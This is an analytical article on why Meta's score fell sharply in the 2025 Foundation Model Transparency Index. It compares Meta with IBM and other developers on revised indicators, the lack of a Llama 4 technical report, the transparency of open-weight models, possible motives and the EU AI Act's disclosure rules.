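Meta scored 31 in 2025, 29 points lower than in 2024 and 23 lower than in 2023. (In one passage, Wan and colleagues mistakenly give the 23-point fall as the change from 2024.) Meta seems to have disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 2. The rewritten questions also seem to have been harder to satisfy, but they probably explain the smaller part of the fall. Meta also put little new information into its 2025 report and missed some points for facts it had already published elsewhere.

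### How other companies did on the new questions

All six companies that appear in every edition lost points in 2025, as one would expect from a harder test. The Index's average score fell by 17 points, mostly because different companies took part. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the five that dropped out had averaged just over 60. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost only six points on average.

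| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

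Only Mistral's score fell more than Meta's, and Mistral had made two changes that Meta had not. Its flagship went from an open model to a closed one, and it left its report for the Index team to write.

The best comparison for Meta is the six other companies that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025. Their median change was a loss of four points. If the new questions lowered Meta's score by about as much, they explain only a small part of its fall. A loss of 14 points, the size of OpenAI's, would account for about half, but OpenAI had also become less open. In 2025 it no longer named its provider of computing power, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure in 2024.

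IBM is a useful comparison because its total was close to Meta's in 2024 and both companies' 2025 flagships had open weights.

| Domain | Meta, 2024 | Meta, 2025 | IBM, 2024 | IBM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 15 of 32 | 7 of 34 | 22 of 32 | 34 of 34 |
| Model | 25 of 33 | 12 of 30 | 22 of 33 | 28 of 30 |
| Downstream | 20 of 35 | 12 of 36 | 20 of 35 | 33 of 36 |

In 2024 Meta scored higher than IBM in the model domain and tied with it downstream. In 2025 Meta scored far below IBM in all three domains, so a company in a position similar to Meta's in 2024 could do very well on the new questions.

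IBM's gain doesn't rule out harder questions. The Index team supplied sample answers for the first time in 2025, and almost every IBM answer followed their format, so some of the gain probably came from better preparation. IBM may also have had less to hide. It reported that its eight-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build. Stanford's center also has a partnership with IBM, though Wan and colleagues state that such ties did not affect the results.

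### Where the revision hurt Meta in particular

One change in the revision especially hurt the scores of open-model developers, because closed developers had fewer points to lose from it. In 2024 Meta earned six points for basic facts about Llama 2, such as its size and architecture. In 2025 a single indicator covered most of these facts. Meta earned that point for Llama 4, plus one for a fuller description of the architecture and one for naming the model it was derived from. Its points for this subject therefore fell from six to three, although it was about as open on the subject as before.

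The team also merged the old subdomains on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one with five indicators. Meta had earned five of the seven points in the old risks subdomain. At that rate it would have earned three or four of the new five, but it earned one. The smaller number of indicators therefore explains only one or two of the four points Meta lost.

New subjects explain little of the fall. Wan and colleagues describe three subdomains as completely new: other resources, post-deployment monitoring and accountability. Meta earned two of the 12 points in these subdomains and 29 of the other 88, or 33%. At the 60% rate it achieved across the whole Index in 2024, it would have earned about 53 of those 88. This is only a rough check, because many of the 88 indicators were also new or stricter.

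### The same subjects compared

Scoring Meta's 2024 report on Llama 2 against the 2025 questions would best show whether Meta's score fell because it disclosed less or because the questions got harder, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing this. Instead, they compare companies' answers over time on the nine indicators that stayed the same, and give examples of companies disclosing less.

The table below is a looser comparison of 11 subjects where the old and new indicators cover similar facts and Meta's earlier result is known or easy to infer. It assumes that in 2024 Meta kept the points for computing power it had earned in 2023.

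| Subject | Llama 2, 2024 | Llama 4, 2025 | Meta's 2025 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Point | Point | Link to the download page |
| Data size | Point | Point | Total tokens for each model |
| Owner of the hardware | Point | Point | Meta's own clusters |
| Carbon emissions | Point | Point | 1,999 tons |
| Energy use | Point | No point | Chip-hours and watts, but no total |
| Training time | Point | No point | Chip-hours, but no days or weeks |
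| Number of chips | Point | No point | Type of chip only |
| Instructions for creating data | Point | No point | Blank |
| Training stages | Point | No point | Blank |
| Training objectives | Point | No point | Blank |
| Permitted and prohibited behavior | Point | No point | Description of a separate filter |

Meta kept four of the 11 points. The list makes the decline look larger than it was because it includes all five regressions that Wan and colleagues name for Meta: the number of chips, the instructions, the stages, the objectives and the model's behavior.

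On two of the five, Meta disclosed less than before. In 2024 it reported training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which probably earned it the one point it gained for computing power that year. For Llama 4 it named the H100 but not how many it used. Meta had also published instructions it gave to the people who created data for Llama 2. The new indicator is more demanding because it covers each of the five largest sources of such data, but Meta left it blank and would have failed under either version.

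Meta lost the points for training stages and objectives because it left them out of the report, though it had covered both in its launch announcement. It also lost the energy point, though a reader can estimate the total from the figures Meta gave.

The regression on model behavior is the most doubtful. For Llama 2, Meta relied on a passage in its technical report that named three categories of risk (criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine). Wan and colleagues overstate the change when they write that Meta made no similar disclosure for Llama 4 "via any means". Meta's answer listed the hazards that its Llama Guard 4 filter screens for, which include crimes, hate, self-harm and specialized advice. The scorers rejected the answer because Meta didn't explain how it applies the filter to Llama 4's outputs, which is a fair reason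 to withhold the point.

The 2024 score may also have been too high. In 2023, Meta earned none of the three points for model behavior, even though the Llama 2 technical report was already public. Its score in that area is therefore no lower than it was in 2023.

The five named regressions account for five of the 29 points Meta lost, and energy and training time account for two more. Most of the other losses are on subjects whose indicators changed too much to compare directly.

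### The missing technical report

Meta published a detailed technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4, which had only a model card, a launch announcement and other web pages. The lack of a report did not have to lower Meta's score under the 2025 method, because companies could write new facts directly into their answers. IBM did so for risk evaluation, giving its model's test scores for seven kinds of harm, including deception and discrimination.

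Meta mostly reused what it had already published. Of its 49 answers in the report Stanford CRFM published, 43 link to existing web pages. Of the other six, only the answer on intermediate tokens earned a point, and it contained no new facts. Meta's score therefore mostly reflects how well its existing documents fit the questions.

Because of this, the missing technical report hurt Meta's score. Meta scored zero on the three indicators for data processing, the two for training stages and objectives, and the three covering which safety mitigations it used, which risks they addressed and how well they worked. Such details fit naturally in a technical report, and Llama 2's had described how Meta curated its data. A similar report on Llama 4 might have earned several of these eight points, though not necessarily, since Wan and colleagues find that model cards and technical reports often omit even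 basic facts about a model.

Meta also seems to have gained little during the correspondence over its provisional scores. Its published report marks only two answers as updated, both on mitigations, and neither earned a point. If the stray total of 28 in the paper is an earlier score, Meta gained three points late in the process. The average company gained almost ten points during the response period, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

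### Open weights and transparency

Meta scored low even though it is known for releasing its models' weights. The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight with closed ones. The open developers led in every domain, but much of their lead comes from IBM, and without it they average 39.

Scores also vary widely among the open developers. IBM and AI21 Labs average about 81, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, arguably the best-known open developers, average about 30 and all finished in the bottom half. (Wan and colleagues also give the two averages as 82.5 and 25.3, which do not match the published scores.)

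Releasing the weights reveals a lot about the model but little about how the company built it or how people use it, and Meta's results follow this pattern.

| Subdomain, 2025 | Meta | Average of all 13 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | 75% | 38% |
| Model access | 50% | 40% |
| Capabilities | 50% | 40% |
| Model mitigations | 0% | 37% |
| Usage data | 0% | 25% |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 29% | 43% |
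| Acceptable use policy | 40% | 69% |

Wan and colleagues also counted the indicators on which each pair of companies received the same score. Meta matched Alibaba on 75 of the 100 indicators and DeepSeek on 71. It matched Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, its fellow members of the Frontier Model Forum, on 65 to 68.

Two companies with low scores will match fairly often because both miss most points. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. By that measure, Alibaba is still the closest to Meta, at 0.39, followed by DeepSeek at 0.33. Google is at 0.31 and OpenAI at 0.23. Meta's pattern of disclosure therefore looked somewhat more like that of the Chinese open developers than its large American rivals'.

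### Possible motives

Meta gave no reasons for the 51 answers it left blank, so any account of its motives is a guess. Other companies gave at least general reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said the information missing on 27 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that details about training data could help people poison that data, and that figures on computing power and architecture could reveal trade secrets.

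Fear of copyright lawsuits could explain why Meta's data sources stayed vague in every edition, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in its score. Wan and colleagues suggest that such lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and the sums can be large, as in Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic*. But authors had already sued Meta over Llama in July 2023, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, three months before Llama 2 came first in the Index. Also, 21 of the 29 lost points were in the model and downstream domains, where few questions bear on copyright. In 2025 Meta even scored slightly above average on data acquisition (33% against 31%) and data properties (20% against 15%).

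Competition is another possible motive. Companies now spend heavily on computing power and may see the details as an advantage over rivals. This could explain why Meta withheld its costs, the number of chips it used and its data processing methods. It explains less well why Meta didn't disclose total computing power, since Meta published the parameter and token counts that outsiders need to estimate it. It also doesn't explain why Meta left the answers on training stages blank, since it had described those stages when promoting the model.

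A third hypothesis is that companies selling to consumers disclose less because consumers rarely ask about a model's data and risks, while businesses that build on the model may want to know. The four companies that Wan and colleagues class as selling mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both markets averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5.

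Meta's classification as a consumer company is debatable. Under the paper's rule, a company serves both markets if it has a consumer app and runs its own service that gives developers access to its flagship model. Meta's transparency report mentions such a service, the Llama API, to which researchers could request access. If Meta belongs in the mixed group, its 31 points are almost exactly average for that group. Either way, Meta already had a huge consumer business when it came first in 2023, so this hypothesis may help explain why its score is low but not why it fell.

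Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation between companies to the companies' own choices. IBM earned every upstream point, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The breadth of Meta's decline fits this view. Meta left blank some questions that carried little obvious legal or commercial risk. For example, it didn't say whether it had a policy to protect whistleblowers, though it could have earned that point by saying it had none. The simplest explanation is that Meta gave the report a low priority in 2025, though the evidence for this is indirect.

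### European disclosure rules

The European Union's AI Act may make some of the missing information about training data public, because it requires developers that offer foundation models on the EU market to publish a summary of that data. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties from August 2, 2026. Companies wrote their reports for the Index in May and June 2025, so the law probably had little effect on that year's scores.

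Meta did not sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which is one way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from publishing the data summary. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, helped write the code. Companies that signed it at least in part scored 11 points higher on average than those that did not, but the gap is four points without IBM.

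The Index team aligned its 2025 data questions with the EU's template for these summaries, so Meta could answer some of the questions it left blank by publishing a summary. Wan and colleagues, whose paper on the 2025 edition was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, expected the requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward. No new edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.
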